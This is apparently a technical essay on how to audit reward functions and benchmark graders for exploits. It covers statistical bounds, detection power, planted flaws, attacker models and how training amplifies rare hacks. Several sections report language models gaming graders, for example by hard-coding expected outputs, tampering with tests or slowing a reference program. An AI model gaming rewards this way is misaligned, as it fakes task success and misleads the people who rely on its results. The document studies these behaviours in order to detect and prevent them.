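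One possible reason is how the bounds are calculated. In the F-16 experiment, Pedrielli and colleagues calculated them from the 50 repeated runs. If the competition figures also came from repeated runs, an error shared by every run would not make the estimates differ, so it would not widen the bound. The number of inputs probably matters too. The F-16 test had three, while the fixed format for the five cars has 40 (20 throttle and 20 brake values), which Part-X had to model with at most 2,000 simulations.

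In the journal version of their paper, Pedrielli and colleagues suggest that engineers keep adding tests until the estimated probability of an undiscovered violation is acceptable. An auditor who applied that rule to the robot's program would stop almost immediately. A few thousand independent random tests can easily check the estimate, and they would have shown that the figure for AT52 was wrong.

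### Good–Turing: estimating the behaviour not yet seen

Böhme's STADS framework borrows from ecology and makes no assumption about smoothness. Ecologists catch a sample of insects and estimate how many species they have missed. In software testing, each test corresponds to a caught insect, and the insect's species corresponds to some observable behaviour, such as the path the test takes through the code.

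The main tool is an estimator that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If f₁ is the number of species that appeared exactly once in n tests, the probability that the next test shows a new species is about f₁/n. This is because exactly f₁ of the n tests showed a species that no other test showed, and each of those would have shown a new species if it had come last.

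Böhme turns this into an estimate of risk by counting a failure as its own species. If no test has failed yet, a first failure would be a new species, so the probability that the next test fails cannot exceed the probability that it finds a new species. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 random answers to a grader, all verdicts are correct, and 12 paths through the code are each taken exactly once. The estimated chance that the next test finds a new species is 12/10,000, or 0.0012, and the chance that it exposes a flaw should be no higher.

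This figure is looser than the 0.0003 from the rule of three, but the method can also predict how much further testing would help. If 6 paths appeared exactly twice, a standard formula estimates that 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 paths remain undiscovered. Another formula predicts that 10,000 further tests would reduce the chance of finding a new path on the next test from 0.0012 to about 0.00044.

Böhme defends such extrapolation against an old objection that software gives no basis for it. Böhme quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who compared programs with bridges. A bridge behaves continuously, so engineers can test a few critical points and predict the rest, but a program can behave quite differently on the next input. Böhme replies that the estimators don't rely on continuity. Böhme concedes that anyone can write a small program with a branch that almost never runs, but argues that typical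 programs are not like that.

The robot's program has three paths, and in 10,000 random tests the two ordinary ones will each appear many times. If the search is clean, the error-code path has not appeared, so f₁ is zero and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of discovering a new path is also zero. The rule of three still allows p to be as high as 0.0003. Good–Turing uses the rare behaviours that testers have seen to estimate those they have not, so it needs a program with many behaviours of varying rarity. A large grader may have them, but an auditor should not treat an estimate of zero from a small grader as a bound.

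Adaptive searches cause the same problem for the estimator as for the rule of three. Most modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each test reaches, keep the inputs that reached something new and make small changes to them, so the probability of finding a particular flaw rises during the search. In STADS, Böhme ran such a fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates still performed reasonably well. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators built for non-adaptive testing substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of risk.

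Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found the opposite error when tests are independent and one test can reach many pieces of code. The usual calculation then counts each piece as a separate species. In their example, the hundredth test enters a part of the program that no earlier test reached, and the number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme count the tests that reached at least one piece no other test reached, which gives 3 out of 100. On eight real programs, this reduced the typical error to about a fifth.

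They also tried adaptive fuzzing on the same programs. An existing estimator designed for that setting was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Their own estimator was too high by a factor of about 30 on average. The second error is much safer for an auditor because it leads to wasted tests rather than a false sense of security.

Some researchers hope that the effect of adaptation fades late in a search, once the number of pieces of code seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this for estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach. The study will compare fuzzers with and without feedback, and use artificial programs in which the amount of reachable code is known. Until there are results, an auditor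 who wants a dependable bound should get it from independent tests.

### Showing that failures are extremely rare

Even with ideal random tests, showing that a failure rate is very low takes a great deal of testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software whose failure could kill people. In civil aircraft, a common target for such failures is one in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, an engineer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to support that bound, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take over 300 years.

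Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of program versions written by separate teams. Two versions that each fail once in a thousand cases will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent, and testing cannot establish independence at the failure rates that matter. Auditors who combine two graders face the same problem, because programmers often overlook the same awkward answers.

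This kind of testing is more practical for reward programs, because tests can be fast and training runs are finite. Suppose a team wants 95% confidence that ten million calls, drawn from the same distribution as the tests, have at least a 95% chance of containing no failure. The team needs about 584 million tests without a failure, or about 58 per call. A small program that runs 1,000 times a second could complete them in about a week. A grader that takes ten seconds to run a test suite would take 185 years on one machine, or about ten weeks on a thousand.

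In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief about p and updates it as results arrive. If the auditor starts with no preference among the values of p between 0 and 1, then after n clean tests the probability that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

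When m is n + 1, this probability is exactly one half. A clean run therefore gives roughly even odds of another clean run of the same length, and much worse odds of one a thousand times longer. To become confident of a very low failure rate after a feasible number of tests, the auditor has to be fairly confident of it beforehand.

### Using evidence from before the tests

Such prior confidence can be reasonable, for example if an auditor has read the code or has a proof that covers most of the inputs. But Bayesian calculations normally need a complete prior, with a probability for every range of p, and nobody has evidence that detailed. In conservative Bayesian inference, the auditor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, and the calculation assumes the worst about the rest. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) applied this approach to experts who can state their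 confidence in a single limit on the failure probability but nothing more.

For a reward program, the auditor might state a probability θ that there are no counterexamples at all. Suppose the aim is to show that p is at most b. In the worst case, the remaining probability of 1 − θ belongs entirely to values of p just above b, which are the hardest to tell apart from acceptable ones. After n clean tests, the probability that p is above b is then

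(1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ).

The table shows how many clean tests bring this down to 5% when b is 0.0003. The rule of three gives about 10,000.

| Prior probability of no counterexamples (θ) | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17,100 |
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior evidence can reduce the number of tests needed by three-quarters or more, and weak evidence increases it. Unlike testing, the prior also supports a claim about unlimited runs. If the program has a 90% probability of having no counterexamples, it has at least a 90% probability of never failing.

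But this result depends heavily on θ, which an auditor can easily set too high. In Rajan's audit of coding tasks, a strong attacker found an exploit in 35 of the 49 test suites in at least one run, and found none in the other 14 (29%). An auditor with a similar test suite and no other evidence could hardly justify a θ above 29%, and would need about 12,800 clean tests, more than the rule of three requires.

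Clean tests may also barely raise θ. Suppose the auditor of the robot's program is initially 90% sure that it has no counterexamples, and thinks that any flaw would be a single bad reading. Ten thousand clean random tests raise that confidence only to 91.3%, because a program with such a flaw would pass them all 86% of the time.

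## Measuring how likely the search was to find a flaw

Ten thousand clean random tests are weak evidence that the robot's program is safe, because they would probably miss a single bad reading. Likewise, a clean guided search is evidence of safety only to the degree that it would have found a flaw if there had been one.

The *detection power* of a search, written β, is the probability that it finds a flaw, given that the program has one. Suppose that before the search the auditor puts the probability of a flaw at π, which is 1 − θ in the notation of the previous calculation. A search can then be clean because the program has a flaw that the search misses, with probability π(1 − β), or because the program has no flaw, with probability 1 − π. The chance that a flaw remains after a clean search is the probability of a missed flaw divided by the probability of a clean search:

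π(1 − β) / (π(1 − β) + 1 − π).

| Chance of a flaw before the search (π) | After a clean search with β = 0.2 | With β = 0.5 | With β = 0.9 | With β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

If the chance of a flaw is 50% before the search, a clean search with a detection power of 0.9 lowers it to 9%, but one with a detection power of 0.2 lowers it only to 44%. For the robot, a search of 1,500 different sensor readings has a 2.3% chance of including any particular bad reading. If a single bad reading is the only flaw the auditor suspects, a clean search lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 49.4%.

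The bound for random tests also gives their detection power, β. Ten thousand random tests have at least a 95% chance of detecting any flaw that affects more than 0.03% of inputs, and a lower chance of detecting rarer flaws.

Software engineers studied detection power, under the name "testability", long before anyone audited reward programs. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, ask whether a long run of successful tests means that a program has few faults or that the tests are ineffective. Earlier researchers had used testability to calculate a confidence level that a program had no faults. Bertolino and Strigini object that two programs can have the same confidence level but deserve different degrees of trust. For example, with a β of 0.95, a clean search leaves a 0.6% chance of a flaw if π was 10%, and 31% if π was 90%. Bertolino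 and Strigini therefore prefer to calculate the probability that the program is free of faults, as the formula above does.

A checker that misses some failures also lowers β, the probability that the search finds a flaw if one exists. If a search has a 90% chance of reaching a counterexample, but the checker recognises that counterexample only half the time, β is 0.45. If the chance of a flaw was 50% before the search, finding none leaves a 35% chance, compared with 9% if the checker recognises every counterexample.

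A single value of β can hide large differences in how well a search finds different kinds of flaw. Suppose the auditor thinks any flaw is equally likely to be broad, such as a wrong threshold, or narrow, such as one bad error code. If the search finds 95% of broad flaws and 2% of narrow ones, its β is 48.5%. After a clean search, any remaining flaw is almost certainly narrow, so a second search of the same kind has a β of only about 6.5%. The auditor would probably learn more from a different method.

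### Severe testing

Mayo's well-known account of scientific evidence, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), starts from the same idea. Mayo argues that a claim is well tested only if it has passed a test that probably would have found flaws in it, had there been any. If a method had little or no ability to find flaws, Mayo calls the result "bad evidence, no test". *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) notes that this basic principle is not very controversial. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the principle to predictive algorithms, with a test designed so that one that predicts the wrong thing will very probably fail.

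According to *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), a claim passes a severe test only if the data agree with it and it would very probably not have passed so well had it been false. Any clean search meets the first condition for the claim that the program has no flaw. Whether it meets the second depends on β. Mayo adds that a sincere attempt to find flaws is not enough. A team that spends a month attacking its own grader in good faith has hardly tested it if the team's method cannot find the likely flaws.

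Severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, which is different from how probable the claim is. Mayo illustrates the difference with the Higgs particle, which physicists thought probably existed well before experiments established it around 2012. A very simple reward program might have a 1% prior chance of a flaw (π). After a clean search with a 0.2 chance of finding an existing flaw (β), the chance of a flaw is 0.8%, so the program is probably fine, but the search has contributed almost nothing to that conclusion. A complicated grader with a π of 90% can pass a search with a β of 0.9 and still have a 47% chance of a flaw. An auditor who reports only the final probability hides how much the search contributed, so it is better to report β and π separately.

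Mayo also criticises the Bayes factor, a common Bayesian measure of evidence that compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. For a clean search, the Bayes factor in favour of "no flaw" is 1/(1 − β), so it depends on detection power. Two of the criticisms are still useful warnings about how to calculate β.

Selective reporting makes a clean search weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a team runs ten independent searches, each with a 0.9 chance of detecting a flaw if one exists (β = 0.9), and reports only one that was clean. If the reward function has a flaw, the chance that at least one search misses it is 65%, so the whole procedure has a detection power of only 35%. With even odds beforehand, the chance that a flaw remains is 39%, compared with 9% after a single clean search. Readers can account for the other nine searches only if they know about them.

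The other warning concerns hypotheses that leave out some of the possibilities. In one of Mayo's examples, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it strongly favours "90% of swans are white" over that claim, although it is a very poor test of the 90% figure. Similarly, a search that tries every error code and finds nothing strongly favours "no flaw" over "a bad error code", but it may have no power against a wrong threshold or a parser bug. The β in the formula has to cover every kind of flaw that the auditor thinks possible.

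Severity is close to what statisticians call the power of a test, but The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of an earlier book by Mayo, distinguishes the two. Power concerns the chance of crossing a fixed line between pass and fail, whereas severity takes account of how well the claim passed. The steam condenser from the falsification experiments passed several searches with a lowest robustness of about 0.0003. A search whose lowest value was well inside the safe range would have been a more severe test, if flawed systems usually produce low values. Some flawed programs don't produce low values, as the robot's error code shows.

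### Planting known flaws

An auditor rarely knows β but can estimate it by adding a known flaw to each of several copies of the reward program and running the same search, with the same budget, on every copy. The estimate is the share of these flaws that the search finds. If it finds 18 of 20, the estimate is 90%, but with so few copies the 95% lower bound is only 72%. If the original program was as likely as not to have a flaw before the search, the chance that it has one after a search that finds nothing is 9% for a β of 90% and 22% for a β of 72%.

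The choice of flaws can matter more than their number. Suppose the auditor makes four copies of the version of the robot's program without the error-code branch and plants a different flaw in each. The search tries 1,500 random inputs, always with a dirty floor.

| Planted flaw | Share of tested inputs that are counterexamples | Chance that the search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The floor counts as finished at 90% instead of 99% | 9% | Almost 100% |
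| The last line multiplies by 48 instead of 12 | 41% | Almost 100% |
| Any reading of 59,000 or more earns full reward | 10% | Almost 100% |
| A reading of 57,005 earns full reward | 0.0015% | 2.3% |

An auditor who planted only the first three would estimate β at 100%. Adding the fourth lowers the average to 76%, although the search is the same. Reporting a separate figure for each kind of flaw is therefore more informative than reporting the average.

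Ordinary search, simple reinforcement learning, and black-box querying with a limited budget could all exploit Ray's planted bugs to get high reward for wrong answers. This shows that the methods can work, but probably overstates how often they would find a flaw that nobody had planted.

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones, for several reasons. The person who plants them can only use flaws they think of, and may well have designed the search around the same ones. Natural flaws have also survived the programmer's tests and review, which tend to remove obvious mistakes. A planted flaw is usually a change to one line, while many natural ones come from two pieces of code that look reasonable separately, like the missing score in MLE-bench. If the search uses a language model that reads the source, a planted line may also look out of place. However, an auditor can deliberately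 plant a flaw that is harder to find than most natural ones, as in the last row of the table. A low score on planted flaws is still a much clearer result than a high one, because a search that misses flaws its designers thought of will probably miss others too.

Having someone else plant the flaws, and hiding them from the people who run the search, would remove some of this bias. Restoring old bugs from the program's history gives more realistic flaws, but only ones that somebody has already found.

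A related method plants wrong answers instead of flawed graders. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a model produced eight faulty variants of a correct software fix. A shallow test, which checked only that the reported input no longer caused an error, caught at most one. The number caught measures how strong the test is, not how likely a search is to find flaws in it. However, every faulty variant that a test accepts is a counterexample, so planting wrong answers is also a way to search for flaws.

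Rajan used this method on graders for scientific tasks, and the results give a rare estimate of detection power on natural flaws. Rajan corrupted correct outputs in known ways, such as by rescaling them or adding noise, and ran 780 corrupted versions through the graders of 40 tasks. Five graders accepted outputs that they should have rejected. Language models had also attacked these tasks directly, but single attempts had exploited none of the five, and a more persistent agent, with up to an hour per task, had failed on all four that it finished. The direct attacks therefore had a measured detection power of zero on these flaws. Five flaws are very few, and some of them, such as too generous a tolerance, may be of little use to an agent looking for a shortcut. But an auditor who took any of these failed attacks as evidence that no wrong output earns full reward would have drawn the wrong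 conclusion.

### A second attacker on the same tasks

A stronger search can also reveal what a weaker one missed, as in Rajan's audit of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The weaker attacker was Claude Sonnet 4 and the stronger was Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both received the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass, and up to 30 lines of the reference fix, which they were told not to copy. They could propose up to three patches per task, and Rajan ran only those in which the model was reasonably confident.

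Sonnet 4 found 11 hackable tasks, while Sonnet 5.5 found 28, 29 and 28 in its three runs, or 35 different tasks in all. Sonnet 4 therefore found at most 31% of the hackable tasks, and because of this low detection power, at least 24 of its 38 clean results were wrong. If exactly 35 of the 49 tasks are hackable, then π is 71% and β is 31% in the formula, and the chance of a flaw after a clean result is 63%, or 24 out of 38.

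Even the stronger model missed some exploits in each run. A run that found 28 of at least 35 hackable tasks had a detection power of at most 80%, and at least 7 of its 21 clean results were wrong. The counts imply that 21 tasks were found hackable in all three runs, 8 in two and 6 in only one. By Good–Turing reasoning, we would expect a fourth run to find about two more. This estimate covers only what the same model could find with the same prompt.

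The prompt made a large difference. Without the excerpt from the reference fix, Sonnet 5.5 found only 14, 18 and 15 hackable tasks. It often returned the correct fix instead of an exploit, perhaps because the prompt no longer showed which solution to avoid.

These figures count any difference in behaviour from the reference fix, so some of the "exploits" may be valid fixes. Rajan's stricter count requires a difference on an input described in the bug report. On that count, Sonnet 5.5 still found more, with 12, 11 and 9 tasks against 4 for Sonnet 4. Even the stricter count can include harmless differences. In a separate audit of 873 patches from a model's training data, 169 differed on such an input. A language model judged 60 of these to be wrong fixes and 91 to be harmless, and left 18 undecided.

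People can miss flaws too, even when they work carefully. The maintainers of another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks over 404 hours of engineering. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version, and attacks by Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 23 of them. Rajan confirmed each exploit with an additional test that the reference fix passed and the exploit failed.

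### A clean search as a stopping rule

Some teams consider a grader finished when a search finds no flaws in it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model attacks a grader and another repairs it. The system then checks that the grader still accepts honest work, using either a third model or a known correct solution as the solver. The attacker gets three attempts per round, and if all three fail, the system labels the task "robust against the current hacker" and stops.

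In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues used KernelBench, where a model writes programs for graphics processors and the reward depends on how much faster they run than a reference program. In the simplest variant, the attacker could not read the grader's code and the tasks did not share repairs. This variant stopped at the second iteration, when the attacker found no flaw. Zhong and colleagues then scored the repaired grader on attacks by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as without any repairs.

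If the system's own attacker had been as capable as Opus 4.7, with a 61% chance of success on each independent attempt, it would have failed three times in a row only about 6% of the time. The clean search therefore mainly reflected a weak attacker. Another variant, whose attacker could read the grader's code, reached a clean search at the eighth iteration. Its grader blocked all the Opus 4.7 attacks and nearly all the others. The system gave both graders the same label, although the first had blocked none of the Opus 4.7 attacks.

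The full method, with access to the code and shared repairs, never reached a clean search on KernelBench. Its attacker was still finding new exploits when the experiment ended after 14 iterations, but the grader blocked every attack in the evaluation from the eighth iteration on. An attacker that keeps finding exploits gives the repair model more to fix, so an early clean search can be a worse sign than continued discoveries.

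Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and scored the same submissions against each version of the grader. They argue that this is equivalent to running a new set of attacks, because the attackers never saw the grader or its verdicts and so would have submitted the same programs anyway. That is reasonable for blind attackers, but the 0% success rate does not show how the repaired grader would perform against someone who had studied it, or against a policy that adjusts to the reward it receives. Even for blind attacks by Opus 4.7, 49 failures in 49 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

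Blind attackers can also miss a whole type of exploit. While reading one grader, the system's attacker noticed that it could make its own program look fast by slowing down the reference program. It used this idea successfully twice, but none of 49 blind attempts on the same task did so.

### Attacks with and without the source code

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested an improved version of the system with new attacks on the repaired graders. In this version, the grader ran in a separate environment that received only the agent's output files. After up to 15 rounds of attack and repair, new agents made three attempts on each task, with or without the grader's source code. A language model judged whether each success was a real exploit.

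On 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line, Claude Opus 5 originally succeeded in 69.9% of attacks without the source. After the repairs, it succeeded in 12.1% of attacks without the source and 63.1% of trials with it. The difference was larger on KernelBench, where Opus 5 failed every attempt on all 53 tasks without the source but succeeded in 81.1% of trials with it.

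These pairs of results give another estimate of detection power, because any exploit that an attacker finds with the source is still there when the attacker doesn't have it. The table includes SETA, a set of automatically generated command-line tasks. The counts for Zeng and colleagues come from their reported percentages.

| Tasks | Search that returned clean results | Clean results | Clean results known to be wrong | Share of exploitable tasks that the search found |
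|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 49 tasks (Rajan) | Sonnet 4 | 38 | At least 24 | At most 31% |
| Terminal Bench, 102 tasks (Zeng and colleagues) | Opus 5 without the source | 84 | At least 55 | At most 25% |
| SETA, 155 tasks (Zeng and colleagues) | Opus 5 without the source | 77 | At least 56 | At most 58% |
| KernelBench, 53 tasks (Zeng and colleagues) | Opus 5 without the source | 53 | At least 47 | 0% |

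In every row, most of the clean results were wrong. The KernelBench row also shows that a search can put a tight bound on an attack's success rate and still have almost no power to detect flaws. All 159 blind attempts failed, so the average success rate of such attacks is probably below 2%. But at least 47 of the 53 graders were exploitable, and the same model could find the exploits once it had read the code.

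An auditor should therefore give the attacker the source code, even if the policy will never see it. Zeng and colleagues found that this also improves the repairs. When the system's own attacker had the source, Opus 5 later succeeded in 12.1% of blind attacks on the finished Terminal Bench graders and 63.1% of attacks with the source. When the system's own attacker had to work without the source, those rates were 25.8% and 91.2%.

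The chance of finding a flaw also depends on the number of attempts. Across the three benchmarks, Opus 5 had originally exploited 295 tasks without the source, and after the repairs it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. For any one task, three independent failures put a 95% upper bound of 63% on the chance that the next attempt succeeds. (This figure is unrelated to the 63.1% success rate with the source.) Most of the 201 tasks are probably much safer than that, since tasks with a 63% success rate would rarely survive three attempts. But three attempts would miss an exploit that works one time in five about half the time, and one that works one time in a hundred 97% of the time.

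An auditor would need 59 attempts, all failures, to bring the bound for a single task down to 5%. That may be affordable. On Terminal Bench, attack and repair together cost an average of about $1.45 per task in recorded model fees, with up to 45 attacks allowed per task. However, that process used a cheaper model than Opus 5.

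## Why training tests a reward function harder than an audit does

Zhong and colleagues' attacker had at most 30 attempts per task, a small search compared with a training run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs in which small language models solved programming problems. The runs contained more than 19.3 million rollouts, or single attempts by the policy at a task, about 59,000 per run. An exploit that turns up once in 65,536 attempts has about a 60% chance of appearing in a run of that length.

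Training also changes the policy in response to what it finds. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes that training reinforces an exploit just as it would a real solution. An auditor's random tests, by contrast, come from the same distribution throughout the audit.

### How a rare reading becomes routine

Suppose an accidental knock makes the cleaning robot's sensor return the error code in one of every 65,536 episodes when training begins. The odds of the exploit are 1 to 65,535. If each round of training doubles those odds, the robot will trigger the code in half of its episodes after 16 rounds and in 94% after 20.

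The bound of 0.0003 from 10,000 clean random tests is still correct for uniformly random readings. But once the robot triggers the code in half of its episodes, its failure rate is more than 1,600 times that bound.

Such rapid growth is plausible because of how common training methods assign credit. Deng and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation, in which the policy attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt out of G earns full reward and the rest earn nothing, the successful attempt scores √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. If half the group succeeds, each success scores only 1. Training therefore reinforces a rare exploit most strongly on tasks that the policy cannot yet solve legitimately.

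This may explain why, in *SimHack*, runs that put easy problems first began hacking earlier than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering grouped the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions were available to compete with the exploit.

### Exploits that spread during training

How often a policy cheats before training is a poor predictor of how soon hacking will take hold. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat. Some policies that cheated more at the start took much longer to reach onset, while others that rarely cheated found the exploit and quickly began using it more often. More rollouts per problem could lead to earlier onset, presumably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit.

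The failure that spreads during training may not be the one that was most common beforehand. In one environment, the model could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, most programs that passed only those tests were genuine but incorrect attempts, and few hard-coded the expected outputs. Hard-coding nevertheless came to dominate during training. An auditor who sampled the starting policy and studied its typical failures would have concentrated on the incorrect attempts rather than on hard-coding.

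Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied when reward hacking begins by planting known flaws in a language model judge. The judge gave a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as praise of the answer within the answer itself. No hacking occurred in any of the eight settings during the first 60 training steps, so an auditor who stopped watching then would have found none. Hacking began in six settings between steps 68 and 478, and in five of those its frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. It never appeared in the other two, though the experimenters suspect it might have with more training.

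Some evidence also comes from larger models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning. On a tool-use benchmark, the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. At those rates, DeepSeek-V3 would have a 55% chance of completing 100 independent tests without an exploit, while R1-Zero would have less than a one-in-a-million chance. The comparison is only suggestive because it covers a single model family.

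Exploits can be hard to notice even as they become more common. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) shows that, on two sets of reasoning tasks, accuracy on the training problems rises sharply while accuracy on held-out problems stagnates or fluctuates. The paper warns that a model can exploit a shortcut while writing plausible reasoning that conceals it.

### Small error in testing, large regret after training

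Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse rewards learned from data using two quantities that make the gap between testing and training precise. The *expected error* is the average squared difference between a reward function and the true reward over a fixed distribution of inputs. The *regret* of a policy is how much less true reward it earns, on average, than the best policy. Tests on a fixed distribution can estimate the expected error, but designers care about regret.

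A reward function can have a tiny error and still allow the largest possible regret. Suppose the reward function is the version of the robot's program that returns `3 * c` for an unfinished floor but still has the error-code branch, and the true reward is the same program without that branch. The two functions differ only at a reading of 57,005, and by at most 10, so the expected squared error over uniformly random readings is at most 100/65,536, or about 0.0015. A policy that leaves the floor untouched and always triggers the code earns 10 from the program but a true reward of 0. The best policy cleans the floor for a true reward of 10, so the regret is 10.

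A small error does limit the regret if training cannot concentrate on rare inputs. Suppose that no permitted policy makes any input more than C times as likely as it was in the tests, and that training finds the permitted policy with the highest reward. If the expected error in the tests is ε, the average squared error under any permitted policy is at most Cε, so its average reward is wrong by at most √(Cε). This applies both to the trained policy and to the best permitted one, which gives

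regret ≤ 2√(Cε).

For the robot with C = 10, the regret relative to the best permitted policy is at most about 0.25. A policy can trigger the code in every episode only if C is at least 65,536. The bound is then 20, which is uninformative because rewards only run from 0 to 10. Lee and colleagues likewise derive bounds on regret from bounds on error by using coverage, which is how well the data represent what a policy will do.

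*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind that method, makes the same point about reward models fitted to human judgements. Accurate predictions on the original data don't guarantee good behaviour from the optimised policy, which may produce outputs that were rare or absent in those data. A change of prompts alone can make a measurement misleading. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much each improved a language model in training. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted this improvement much better than accuracy on a separate benchmark, which correlated negatively with it.

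These arguments also apply to hand-written rewards, because they do not depend on where the error came from. *Correlated Proxies* treats both kinds together. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits, and calls the proxy hackable if optimising it leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. One example is a traffic simulator with a few automated cars among human drivers. When the automated cars drive much as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a policy trained to raise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

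Results about how quickly a reward model's error shrinks with more data do not apply to hand-written reward programs. Nobody fits such a program to a sample, so an auditor cannot infer from a large data set that its error is small. But the program's errors may be confined to a few branches that an auditor can read, whereas a learned model can be slightly wrong almost everywhere.

### Sixty clean tests for every rollout

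A statistical guarantee for a long training run requires many tests, even without amplification. The earlier figure of about 58 clean tests per call to the reward program also applies to rollouts. To keep the chance of an exploit in T rollouts under 5%, the probability p of an exploit in each rollout must be at most about 0.05/T. Showing this with 95% confidence takes roughly 3/p clean tests, or 60T. A million rollouts therefore need 60 million clean tests, and an average run in *SimHack* would need about 3.6 million.

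Calling the robot's six-line reward function 60 million times takes little compute. But the bound is relevant to training only if the tests resemble the policy's behaviour, and the obvious way to get such tests is to let the starting policy attempt the tasks. The audit would then need sixty times as many rollouts as the training run.

All of this assumes that the policy does not change, which defeats the purpose of training. Honest learning alone can raise the exploit rate before any exploit has earned a reward. As the robot learns to clean the edges of the room, for instance, it drives closer to the walls and knocks its sensor more often. Suppose the initial rate is 0.05 in a million, just low enough for a million rollouts, and it doubles after every 100,000. The expected number of exploits over the million rollouts is then

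100,000 × 0.00000005 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) ≈ 5.1.

The chance of at least one is over 99%, although the audit was correct about the policy it tested.

The planted-flaw experiments suggest that hacking begins sooner when a shortcut is more strongly associated with good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured this association early in training using an odds ratio, where a value above 1 means the two tend to occur together. On the instruction-following tasks, hacking began at step 116 for a shortcut with an odds ratio of 1.09 and at step 478 for one with a ratio of 0.53. They attribute this to training reinforcing a shortcut along with the good answers that contain it. The pattern rests on only six runs in which hacking occurred.

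### Attackers that resemble the policy

A guided search needs fewer than 60T tests if it targets the right patterns. Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker from the same generation of models as the policy is unlikely to miss patterns the policy would find, because similar training data and abilities should lead both models to similar ways of cheating. They would update the attacker periodically for later generations.

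The attacker has some advantages, since it is instructed to cheat and may be able to read the grader's code. But even if the attacker and the policy try similar exploits, the policy makes far more attempts. If an exploit works once in a thousand attempts for both models, an attacker with 30 attempts has a 3% chance of finding it, while a policy with 59,000 rollouts will find it about 59 times. Even the same model does not reliably find the same exploits from one run to the next, as Claude Sonnet 5.5's runs in Rajan's audit showed.

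Two models with the same blind spots can also miss what other attackers would find. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that people have discovered exploits requiring creative leaps that current agents miss. Their hardened Terminal Bench graders reduced the success rate of human-documented exploits only from 50% to 39%. The remaining exploits may not matter if the policy has the same limits as the model used in the audit, but the policy is no longer that model once it has learned from many thousands of rewards.

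An auditor can reduce this difference by training the attacker too. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a "Hacker" against a frozen reward model. A second network, the "Auditor", learned to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations, and the Hacker lost reward when the Auditor detected its exploits. They then trained a new policy with the same reward model, using the trained Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers.

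In one task, the model could cheat on programming problems by hard-coding outputs or tampering with the tests. The table shows the share of cheating answers from the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Cheating answers |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.9% |
| With a reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 32.3% |
| With the Auditor reducing rewards | 18.4% |

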